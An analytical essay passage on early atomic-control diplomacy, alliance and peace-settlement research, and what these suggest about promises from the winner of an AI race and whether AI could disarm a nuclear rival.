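The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British told him about the atomic bomb project. He concluded that other countries would be able to build the bomb too, and that Britain and the United States should consult the Soviet Union before they finished it. In a memorandum of July 1944, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security" unless governments agreed on control "in due time". In March 1945 he said that control would require full access to scientific information, international supervision of every major industrial and military enterprise, and a standing committee of experts to adjust the rules as the technology changed.

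Bohr did not expect openness to come naturally to the Soviet government. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr thought very early consultation essential for this reason. An offer to discuss control would look like a gesture of trust before the bomb existed, but could look like a demand that everyone else stay unarmed once the United States had a monopoly.

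Churchill received Bohr in May 1944 and dismissed the idea. Roosevelt seemed friendlier. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had learned of the project, reported that the president said the problem "worried him to death". Bohr saw Roosevelt on 26 August and left believing that they agreed. Bernstein thinks Roosevelt's apparent agreement was his usual "genial deception", because the president never took up the plan with his advisers and soon did the opposite.

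### The Hyde Park paper and the warning that followed

In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt initialled a short note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. When a bomb was ready, it "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Britain and the United States would continue to collaborate fully after the war until both agreed to stop. A third clause, printed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

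Roosevelt did not show the note to any of his advisers. After he died, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of the note in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Three days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House and discussed the post-war partnership in front of Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bush wrote in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that he could not object with a British official in the room. He also badly misunderstood Bohr's plan, believing that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then leave it in British and American hands, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr's memorandum proposed.

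Roosevelt also asked whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan, or test it at home and only threaten to use it. Bush described his answer the next day in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written to his deputy, the chemist James Conant. He had told Roosevelt that the question needed a thorough debate but that there was no hurry, and Roosevelt had agreed. That was reasonable advice in September 1944, when nobody knew how powerful the bomb would be or whether Japan would still be fighting. But Roosevelt died the following April, before the talks that led directly to the bomb's use had begun, and he had never told Vice-President Truman about the bomb.

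Bush was more worried about a British and American monopoly on the bomb. In another memorandum to Conant (1944), written on 25 September, he reported telling Stimson that Roosevelt seemed to think the two countries could keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace of the world. Bush feared this would push the Soviet Union into a secret effort and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. Stimson doubted they could get the president to give the subject enough attention, but thought they should try, even if they only made "the record complete".

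Bush and Conant finished their paper on 30 September. They predicted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body whose inspectors could enter every atomic laboratory, industrial plant and military facility in the world. According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt. Bush and Conant did continue to work openly on the control of biological weapons, which Restricted Data's *Biological Warfare* (2012) describes as a trial balloon for the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

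### How the question of use narrowed

The project began as insurance against a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed, and the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had by then told Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Yet Groves recalled many years later that Roosevelt had asked him in December 1944 about using the bomb on Germany. The question does not appear in Groves's notes of that meeting or in Stimson's diary.

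Truman's first full briefing on the bomb, on 25 April 1945, lasted 45 minutes at most. He received two papers, which Wellerstein describes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Stimson's warned that the American monopoly would almost certainly end and that an uncontrolled weapon might destroy civilisation. The other, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), argued that peace would be much more likely if the United States kept its lead. Truman thus heard the case for sharing control and the case for staying ahead while his staff were already planning the attack.

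A Target Committee of officers and scientists began choosing cities that spring. In May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials advised by a panel of scientists. Its official task, according to the Nuclear Museum, was to study wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation. That task did not include deciding whether to use the bomb, but by 1 June the committee had recommended using it without warning on a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses".

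According to *The Manhattan Project*, the members discussed over lunch whether to hold a harmless demonstration, but rejected the idea because the bomb might be a dud or the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area. Two weeks later, the scientific panel also found no acceptable alternative to military use.

The physicist Arthur Compton told his staff in Chicago about the committee's findings on 2 June. A group led by James Franck wrote *The Franck Report* (1945) only after this. The report urged a demonstration on a desert or barren island, and warned that an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb's existence. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives that using the bomb might save. Historians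 do not know whether Stimson ever read it.

The scientists won more support for telling other governments first. In the Nuclear Museum's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Oppenheimer and his colleagues recommended informing the Soviet Union, France and China before using the bomb, and asking for their suggestions on cooperation. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June that Truman should tell Stalin. Burr (2005) points out in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* that the committee also recommended at that meeting revoking Britain's right to consent to the bomb's use.

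In July, Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that a bomb was possible, collected about seventy signatures on a petition. It asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb and to consider the arms race that might follow. Truman was already at the Potsdam conference and never saw it. Edward Teller had refused to sign. In a letter reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, he told Szilard that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

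On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin after a meeting at Potsdam and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He said nothing about controlling it. Stalin, who knew about the bomb from his spies, replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. This exchange was all that resulted from the proposals by Bohr, and then the scientific panel, for consultation.

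### Did anyone decide to use it?

American leaders decided to build the bomb, share the work with Britain, keep the Soviet Union out, aim at cities with war industries, and spare Kyoto, Japan's old capital, because Stimson insisted. They mostly assumed that a finished bomb would be used. No surviving document shows Truman comparing using the bomb with leaving it unused and then choosing. Groves told an interviewer in the 1960s that people imagined a formal presidential order to drop the bomb, but "that is not the way it was done".

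Historians disagree about whether Truman made a real choice. According to Burr, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he chose between several forms of diplomacy and war, while Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption he had inherited. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Bernstein also thinks officials had less reason to look for alternatives because they expected the bombing to impress Moscow, although their main aim was to end the war quickly.

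Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman did not fully understand what was about to happen. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one". A telegram he had seen the day before gave dates for two bombs of the type tested in New Mexico, about 6 and 24 August, but did not mention that a second design would be ready too. Wellerstein thinks the destruction of Nagasaki, three days after Hiroshima, surprised him. He admits that most scholars read the diary differently; some think Truman was deceiving himself. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* finds Wellerstein's argument compelling.

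According to all but the first of these accounts, officials postponed the question Roosevelt raised in 1944 until preparations to use the bomb were already under way. Truman might have approved the attacks even after a full debate, but because of the delay, he could have prevented them only by stopping a two-billion-dollar programme in the middle of a terrible war, when all his advisers expected the bomb to be used.

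Truman took control of the bomb's use only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been bombed. On 10 August, when Groves reported that another bomb would be ready within about a week, General Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he could not bear to wipe out another 100,000 people. But the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) shows that he was still considering a third atomic attack a few hours before he received Japan's surrender.

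### What became of the promises to Britain

By the end of the war, the United States had made Britain several promises about the bomb, some of which lasted longer than others.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Never to use the bomb against each other (1943) | Both countries kept it |
| To use it on others only with each other's consent (1943) | Britain consented in July 1945 and gave up the right in January 1948 |
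| To tell other countries about it only by mutual consent (1943) | Britain had doubts about an American technical history published in August 1945, but agreed |
| To exchange information during the project (1943) | Mostly kept for research, with narrower exchange on plants |
| To collaborate fully after Japan's defeat until both agreed to stop (1944) | The United States broke it in 1946 |

The United States could meet the first four with little sacrifice, or had to meet them while it still wanted British help. Only the last depended on American goodwill after victory. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred Americans from sharing most atomic information with any foreign country. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had hardened opinion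 in Congress.

Few members of Congress knew that they were breaking a promise. The UK Parliament's record of the *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) shows that Britain published the Quebec Agreement only in 1954. McMahon later told Churchill that he would not have passed the law in that form if he had seen the agreement. Roosevelt had told Bush in September 1944 that he wanted atomic legislation during the war. That would at least have put the promise and the law before the same people. The Senate never voted on the atomic partnership, although it had approved the UN Charter.

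In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its right of consent in return for limited technical cooperation. Under the same deal, the United States got more of the uranium the two countries had been sharing. Congress did not restore full cooperation until 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to offer again. An ally that helps build a powerful AI system might face a similar gap in cooperation if its only guarantee is a private understanding with a president or chief executive.

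### The Baruch Plan

At Potsdam, Stimson doubted that any system of control could work with a police state, but he changed his mind within weeks. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, arguing that talks held under an implied threat would make the Soviet leaders more suspicious. His successor, Robert Patterson, also wanted an agreement soon. In a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, he told Truman that the Soviet Union would have its own bomb in four to twenty years whatever the United States did.

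In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, with Soviet support. A group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, worked out an American proposal by March. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe work to national governments. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so if one country seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and have plants of their own to fall back on. This came close to a self-enforcing agreement, because a country that cheated would gain perhaps a year's head start but no lasting monopoly. In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee called the plan "a place to begin".

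Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, an appointment Wellerstein considers a mistake. In June, Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that a ban on atomic weapons would come first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months, and arrangements for control would follow.

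The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and let inspectors in while the United States still had its bombs. The inspectors' findings would also have helped American officers choose targets. In a meeting recorded by the Office of the Historian, Admiral Turner told the American delegation that the United States had made "no definite commitment to destroy our stocks". Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way of knowing whether Soviet laboratories had stopped work. Military planners in Washington also doubted that any realistic inspection system could prevent a country from making bombs, according to a paper drafted for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and published by the Office of the Historian.

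Moscow had other objections. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so giving up the veto meant accepting their judgment. The authority would also have had great power over Soviet industry. During the negotiations, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Even a fairer plan might have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to stop it. On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

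### Four years of monopoly

The best evidence that a winner can be trusted is that the United States, the only country with atomic bombs for four years, did not use them to attack the Soviet Union or stop Soviet scientists from building their own. Some Americans discussed doing so. Soon after Gromyko's speech, the chemist Harold Urey told radio listeners in *The United Nations and the Bomb* that the country had three options: do nothing, attack before others had bombs, or secure international control. He thought it would probably do nothing. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not firmly trust.

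In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air, and when the military asked for custody of the atomic bombs that July, he refused. Civilians had controlled the bombs since January 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army. Debate had also delayed the decision about who should control them. In hearings reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Atomic Energy*, a witness warned Congress that the project was losing key people every day because there was no national policy. Wellerstein argues that Truman's revulsion at Hiroshima shaped both his choice of civilian control and his later refusal to use the bomb in Korea.

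One less flattering explanation for American restraint is that the atomic monopoly fell well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and few of its aircraft could drop them. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that attacks on seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

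The bomb was also not very useful in bargaining with the Soviet Union. In May 1945 Stimson compared it to "a royal straight flush", and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, expected it to make the Soviets more manageable, but it did not lead Stalin to give up anything important in Eastern Europe.

Many officials also thought they had plenty of time. In 1945 Groves expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years to build a bomb. *Time* reported that he had given senators a range of 20 to 60 years, while the chemist Irving Langmuir, who had recently visited the Soviet Union, thought three might be enough. As late as July 1949, American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, so Bush and Conant's estimate had been much closer than Groves's.

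These explanations matter because, in the bargaining model, a country about to lose a monopoly has a reason to attack. An American president who had foreseen the Soviet test and could have prevented it with little loss would have faced a harder choice than Truman did. American restraint from 1945 to 1949 is therefore encouraging evidence about how a leader with a strong but limited weapon would act, but weaker evidence about a leader whose AI could disarm a rival at little risk.

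Truman's arrangements for controlling atomic weapons have lasted only in part. Horgan notes in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* that Truman himself began handing weapons to the military, a trend that accelerated under Eisenhower. The rule that only the president may order their use, which was a way of stopping the generals in August 1945, has survived. It has left the decision to one person for more than eighty years, with no role for Congress or the courts.

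### Would an approach in 1944 have worked?

Trying Bohr's proposal would have risked fairly little. He wanted to discuss future control, which did not require giving anyone the bomb's design. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he knew that the Soviet Union had been aware of the project since 1942, so little secrecy was left to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that international control was worth 100 and an arms race 40, and that making the approach would have subtracted 3 from the value of either outcome. A 5 per cent chance of success would then have been enough to justify it.

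Even 5 per cent may be too high. Stalin would have learned little from Roosevelt except that his allies were now willing to tell him, and he could have asked why they had waited. Bohr's plan would also have hindered some of Stalin's aims. At Tehran he had refused international supervision of a vote in the Baltic states, and Bohr was asking him to open every important factory and laboratory in the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway doubts that Stalin would have given up a bomb of his own, whatever Roosevelt told him.

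The approach could also have backfired. The Soviet project was small until Hiroshima, partly because Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, did not fully trust their spies' reports. Official confirmation that the bomb was real might have led Stalin to start the crash programme a year earlier. The approach would also have required the consent of Churchill, who wanted Bohr confined.

A detailed plan for control could hardly have been ready in 1944. Acheson and Lilienthal's group drew on finished plants and tested bombs to work out which activities were dangerous and which an international authority could leave to governments. Waiting did produce this useful knowledge, but only after the United States had used the bomb and Stalin had ordered his own, when each side had more to give up.

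An early approach would more plausibly have helped by making the American government settle its own policy. Roosevelt would have had to read Bush and Conant's advice, reach a decision with Churchill and tell someone in his government what he intended before making an offer in 1944. The Americans still had no agreed position on control at Potsdam the following summer, so Truman would have had little to propose even if Stalin had asked.

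## What studies of many wars show about victors and promises

The United States kept most of its wartime promises to Britain about the bomb but broke the one that depended on American goodwill after victory. A single alliance can't show whether that is typical. Political scientists have counted promises across dozens of wars, which makes it harder to select only the memorable failures. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a promise and what they count as keeping it.

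### How often allies keep their promises

A military alliance commits a state to act later, when a war has made the promise harder to keep. In the 1980s, the first researchers to count how often allies joined each other's wars found that they did so only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, thought this figure understated how often allies kept their promises, because many treaties promise only neutrality or consultation, or apply only to certain enemies. They read the treaties and left out wars that the terms did not cover.

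Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, gives an example of why this matters. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, the United States did not break the Southeast Asia treaty by staying out, because its obligation under that treaty covered only communist aggression. (A separate agreement of 1959 did commit it to Pakistan's defence.)

Storm also describes a study by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann that extended the count to 2003. The newest estimate comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

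| Estimate | Period | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| First counts, 1980s | Mostly before 1945 | About 25% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | 50% (defence pacts alone: 41%) |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | About 67% |

The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* cites a study which found that states kept 66 per cent of their alliance commitments before the Second World War and 22 per cent afterwards. Chiba and his colleagues attribute much of the decline among alliances with many members to a few closely related cases. According to Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not kept any of its alliance commitments since 1945.

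Storm thinks that result reflects the method more than the conduct of the United States. Researchers count only alliances that a war has tested, so they give alliances no credit for preventing war. They also count a promise as kept only if the ally joins the fighting. In 1958 American warships escorted supplies towards Taiwanese-held islands that China was shelling, but the United States did not join the fighting, so they classify it as having abandoned Taiwan. States also tend to sign alliances they expect to want to honour, so even a kept promise may not have changed what anyone did.

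For deciding whether to wait, why states break promises matters more than how often they break them on average. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that leaders were more likely to break an alliance if military strength or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Major powers broke alliances more often than minor ones. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* (Johnson and Wolford) ranks changes in military capability, up or down, among the strongest predictors of a violation. These findings fit the theory that shifts in power lead states to break promises, although a weakened state may break its word simply because it can no longer help.

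### When one side has to disarm

Allies keep their own armies, so a state whose ally deserts it can still fight. The parties to a civil war usually have to merge their forces, and whoever disarms can no longer punish the other side for cheating. Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that this is why only 20 per cent of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Disarming in small steps does not solve the problem, because at some point one side will be unable to defend itself, and the other can wait until then to break the agreement.

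Walter studied 41 civil wars and counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years. Outside powers guaranteed the parties' safety in six of the wars, and all six settlements succeeded. Of the 35 wars without a guarantee, only two ended in a settlement.

That comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in most of the 35 wars the two sides never held formal talks. The difference is still large among the 17 wars in which they did, with settlements succeeding in all six cases with a guarantee and in two of the eleven without one. The two that succeeded without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the rival parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

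The 1979 negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe show how much the parties cared about disarmament. Robert Mugabe, a rebel leader, said he would rather have the rebels control the army and let Ian Smith, the leader of the white minority, have every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army. He called the British and Commonwealth troops stationed with his fighters during the transition "really vital".

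Those troops left in 1980, and the promises still in force after that held up less well. The settlement had reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for whites for seven years, and Mugabe's government abolished them in 1987, when that period ended. From 1983, the government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in the region that supported Joshua Nkomo, Mugabe's former partner in the rebellion. Walter counts the settlement as a success because the original war did not resume.

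Six guarantees are also very few, and one of Walter's coding rules favors her theory. A footnote explains that she coded massive foreign forces as a guarantee "if they brought peace", so forces that failed to bring peace were not counted as failed guarantees. One of the six cases is Lebanon in 1976, when Syria sent 30,000 troops, but most historians date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, and the Syrian army did not leave until 2005.

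Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. As late as 2017, Dwyer's *Window for Peace* found no systematic study of how such guarantees come about. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* disputes that guarantees must be backed by force. It argues that the parties in Central America adopted liberal political practices with international help, and that this achieved much of what Walter expects foreign troops to do.

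In a later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter studied the negotiations. Between 1940 and 1992, 62 per cent of them produced a signed bargain, but the parties failed to carry out almost half of these. She found that outside security guarantees and guaranteed shares of power in the new government did most to get a bargain signed and carried out, and that where one of these guarantees was weak, the other tended to be strong.

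### Whether the written terms matter

Wars between states are a better test of written terms, because both sides usually keep their armies. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires between states after 1945 to find out whether strong agreements lengthen peace or merely appear where peace was likely to last anyway. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace will break down at each point after it begins. Her estimates accounted for how decisive the victory was, the war's toll and the two sides' relative strength.

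Peace lasted longer when the agreement included a demilitarised zone, a joint commission for disputes, peacekeepers or an explicit outside guarantee. States put more effort into agreements after the wars that seemed most likely to restart, so simply comparing strong agreements with weak ones would understate how much strong terms help.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, agree that such terms can help but think researchers have given them too much weight. In their view, peace fails when one side comes to believe it could get a better deal by fighting again. They found that ceasefires were more likely to collapse when outsiders had pushed the parties into them, since the fighting had often not yet shown who was stronger.

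The kind of outside pressure behind a ceasefire seems to affect how long peace lasts. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without such pressure. Military pressure was associated with longer peace, economic pressure made no lasting difference, and diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown. Diplomatic pressure can apparently stop a war without giving either side a reason to keep the peace afterwards.

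Research on peacekeeping supports the same conclusion. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, Fortna objected that earlier writers had studied almost only wars where peacekeepers were sent. She compared these with civil wars that had no peacekeepers and found that peace lasted longer with them. *External intervention in civil wars* (2022), a King's College London thesis, found that a promised guarantee works less well than troops already in place with a mandate to intervene.

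Most of the terms that helped made a surprise attack slower or easier to detect. Inspecting data centres and placing chips in third countries would do something similar for an AI agreement. But in the wars Fortna studied, the side that was warned usually still had an army to respond with.

### The argument for outright victory

Some of this research supports the case for winning first. In 2010 the political scientist Monica Duffy Toft compared how more than a hundred civil wars ended between 1940 and 2002. Wars that ended in a negotiated settlement were more likely to restart than wars that one side won, and peace was most durable after rebel victories. Countries where rebels won also tended to become somewhat more democratic over time.

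Toft's explanation is that a settlement offers everyone benefits but often leaves nobody able to punish a party that returns to violence. A victorious army can punish it. Rebels who defeat a government have also usually built an effective organisation with considerable popular support. She concluded that mediators should pay much more attention to rebuilding the army and police, not that outsiders should let every war run its course.

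Critics have questioned both the comparison and what counts as success. Parties often negotiate because neither can win, and a war is easier to restart when both armies survive, however it ended. Many of the settlements also date from before large peacekeeping missions became common. Quinn, Mason and Gurses found in 2007 that peace was more likely to last after a rebel victory, but also after a settlement that peacekeepers supported.

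Roy Licklider found in 1995 that victories in wars between ethnic or religious groups were more stable than negotiated settlements, but were also more likely to be followed by mass killing of the losers. If victory produces peace partly by killing the people who might fight again, the length of that peace is a poor measure of whether it is desirable.

Toft's main example of a stable rebel victory is Uganda. Yoweri Museveni signed a peace treaty with the government in December 1985 and captured the capital the following month. His movement announced an interim administration to last no more than four years. In 1989 it gave itself another five. Parties could not campaign freely until 2005, and that same year parliament removed the limit on presidential terms. Museveni was still president forty years after his victory.

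Uganda avoided a return to the chaos of the early 1980s, and its economy recovered. But the Lord's Resistance Army, a new rebel group, fought in the north for about two decades. Museveni kept his ability to choose, which met the first condition for safe deferral, but he failed the second by using that ability to postpone the limits on his own rule. In a data set that records only whether the war resumed, such a country looks the same as one whose victors handed over power on time.

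### Why a victor might bind itself

A victorious state may have good reasons to limit its own power. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and argues that the leading state after a great war can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or build institutions that restrain everyone, including itself. The leader's advantage will eventually shrink, but if weaker states accept the institutions, the leader preserves some of its influence for later and has less need to force them to cooperate. The weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned.

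In Ikenberry's first case, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Chaumont in March 1814, the month before Napoleon abdicated, to make no separate peace with him and to remain allied for twenty years. After their victory they continued to consult each other, and in 1818 they admitted defeated France to their councils. Ikenberry thinks the commitments they could make were limited, partly because nobody could be sure that an autocrat such as Tsar Alexander would keep his word.

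He expects democracies to do better. Foreigners can watch a democracy debate its policies and can lobby its officials, and its policies are harder to change suddenly. These features helped the United States reassure its partners after 1945, when it was far stronger and built more institutions than in 1919.

The same features can prevent a democracy from making the promise. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany. In return, the American and British leaders signed treaties promising to defend France against a German attack. The US Senate never voted on the American treaty. The British promise depended on American ratification, so it lapsed too, and France had given up its demand for nothing. A guarantee the Senate had approved during the war would have been worth much more.

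Researchers dispute the statistical evidence on whether democracies are more reliable allies. Leeds found that they broke alliances less often than other states. Nieman and Gibler, writing for the website Political Violence at a Glance, reply that democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where their promises are rarely tested. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, published by the IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, notes that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory. Poland still raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons.

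Ikenberry's critics object more fundamentally that the balance of power may explain the restraint better than the institutions do, a point Randall Schweller made soon after the book appeared. In 1815 Britain dominated the seas but could not have controlled a continent where Russia had a huge army. In 1945 the United States wanted allies against the Soviet Union, so it had reason to treat them well.

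Ikenberry can answer that American officials planned many of the post-war institutions before the Cold War and that the institutions survived the Soviet collapse in 1991. The years after 1991 are the best test available because no other state came close to American power, though Russia's nuclear weapons still kept the United States short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States kept its alliances and in 1995 helped to found the World Trade Organization, whose judges could rule against it. But it also invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation, and it blocked the appointment of new judges to the trade organisation's appeals court, which stopped working in 2019 as a result. American leaders accepted many limits but set some aside when they became inconvenient.

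### Whether governments return wartime powers

Emergency powers raise the same problem within a country. Citizens give their government more power during a crisis and have to hope that it will give the power back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the power of American governments grows sharply in a war or depression and then shrinks, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. It happens partly because new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and because voters get used to what the government does.

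Higgs focused more on what a government is allowed to do than on how much it spends. In 1917 Congress gave the president control over certain financial dealings so that he could stop trade with the enemy. Sixteen years later, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt cited the same law when he closed every bank in the country. Employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the war and still do.

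Spending figures fit the theory less well. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, but fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. Government also grew enormously in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so much of the later growth might have happened without the wars. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also doubt that civil liberties follow a ratchet. Courts and voters have often reversed wartime restrictions, and have sometimes left people with more freedom than they had before the war.

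Britain's record in 1945 is encouraging. Parliament had postponed the general election due by 1940, extending its own term a year at a time. Voters went to the polls two months after Germany surrendered and voted Churchill out while the war with Japan continued. The army did not interfere, and its soldiers voted too.

Formal states of emergency have been harder to end. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four were still in force, the oldest dating from 1933, and that they gave the president access to about 470 special powers. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that let it end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress had to give the president a veto over such votes, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of each house. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed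 it for more than four decades.

Demobilisation was popular and saved a lot of money, whereas few voters notice an old emergency declaration. AI-run surveillance could be cheap and hard to see, so an administration would face little pressure to give it up. The British example also depended on a government that still needed soldiers, officials and police officers to obey it, which might not be true of a government that used AI systems to do their work.

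### Winners with no rival

No data set contains a winner that faced no rival anywhere and could expect never to face one. Every state in the alliance studies still faced other states that could threaten it. In Fortna's ceasefires both sides usually survived, and even Ikenberry's victors could not have conquered everyone else. A rebel army that has taken a whole country probably comes closest, because it has no armed opponent at home, but it still needs taxpayers, soldiers and foreign trade, and it may face hostile neighbours.

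The finding on changes in military strength probably applies to AI, at least in direction. If ordinary changes make states more likely to break alliances, a decisive AI lead should make the leader's promises to rivals less secure, unless the leader has become so rich that keeping them hardly matters to it. The research on guarantees applies less well. In Walter's account, a guarantor needs an interest in the settlement and enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and no outside power would have that force after a decisive victory.

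Toft's result could also apply to an AI race, since a winner with no rivals might well keep the peace for a very long time. But without rivals, there would also be no means of correcting the winner if it governed badly. Ugandans who disliked their new government could at least appeal to foreign donors or leave the country.

The alliance figures are probably too high for promises to the loser of a decisive race, because they come from states that mostly could not ignore one another. They also do not directly measure how often a postponed choice survives. In the earlier worked example, a two-thirds chance of an early promise holding would make waiting better only if the choice had more than a 47 per cent chance of surviving the race. With the post-war figure of 22 per cent, the threshold would be about 15 per cent.

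## How decisive an AI lead would be, and what a race settles on the way

Most of the promises in those studies came from states that still needed one another. The winner of an AI race might not need anyone, but only if its lead could overcome the other side's nuclear weapons and lasted long enough to use. Experts disagree about both conditions. A race could also settle important matters before anyone wins, such as who commands the most capable systems, even if the lead turned out to be small.

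### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon doubts that AI will shift power enough for one nuclear state to conquer another. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leading state could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival only if it could destroy the rival's weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them after launch. He thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to make either possible.

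A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. This would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps to all work, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time if each step were 99.9 per cent reliable, and about 90 per cent of the time if each were 99.99 per cent reliable. A real plan would have some backups, but the attacker would still need to know which reliability figure was closer to the truth. AI might improve simulations of the strike, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell better forecasts from misleading ones.

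The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. A cyberattack would probably disable the defender's command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. To counter cyberattacks, Fearon proposes disconnecting those systems more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

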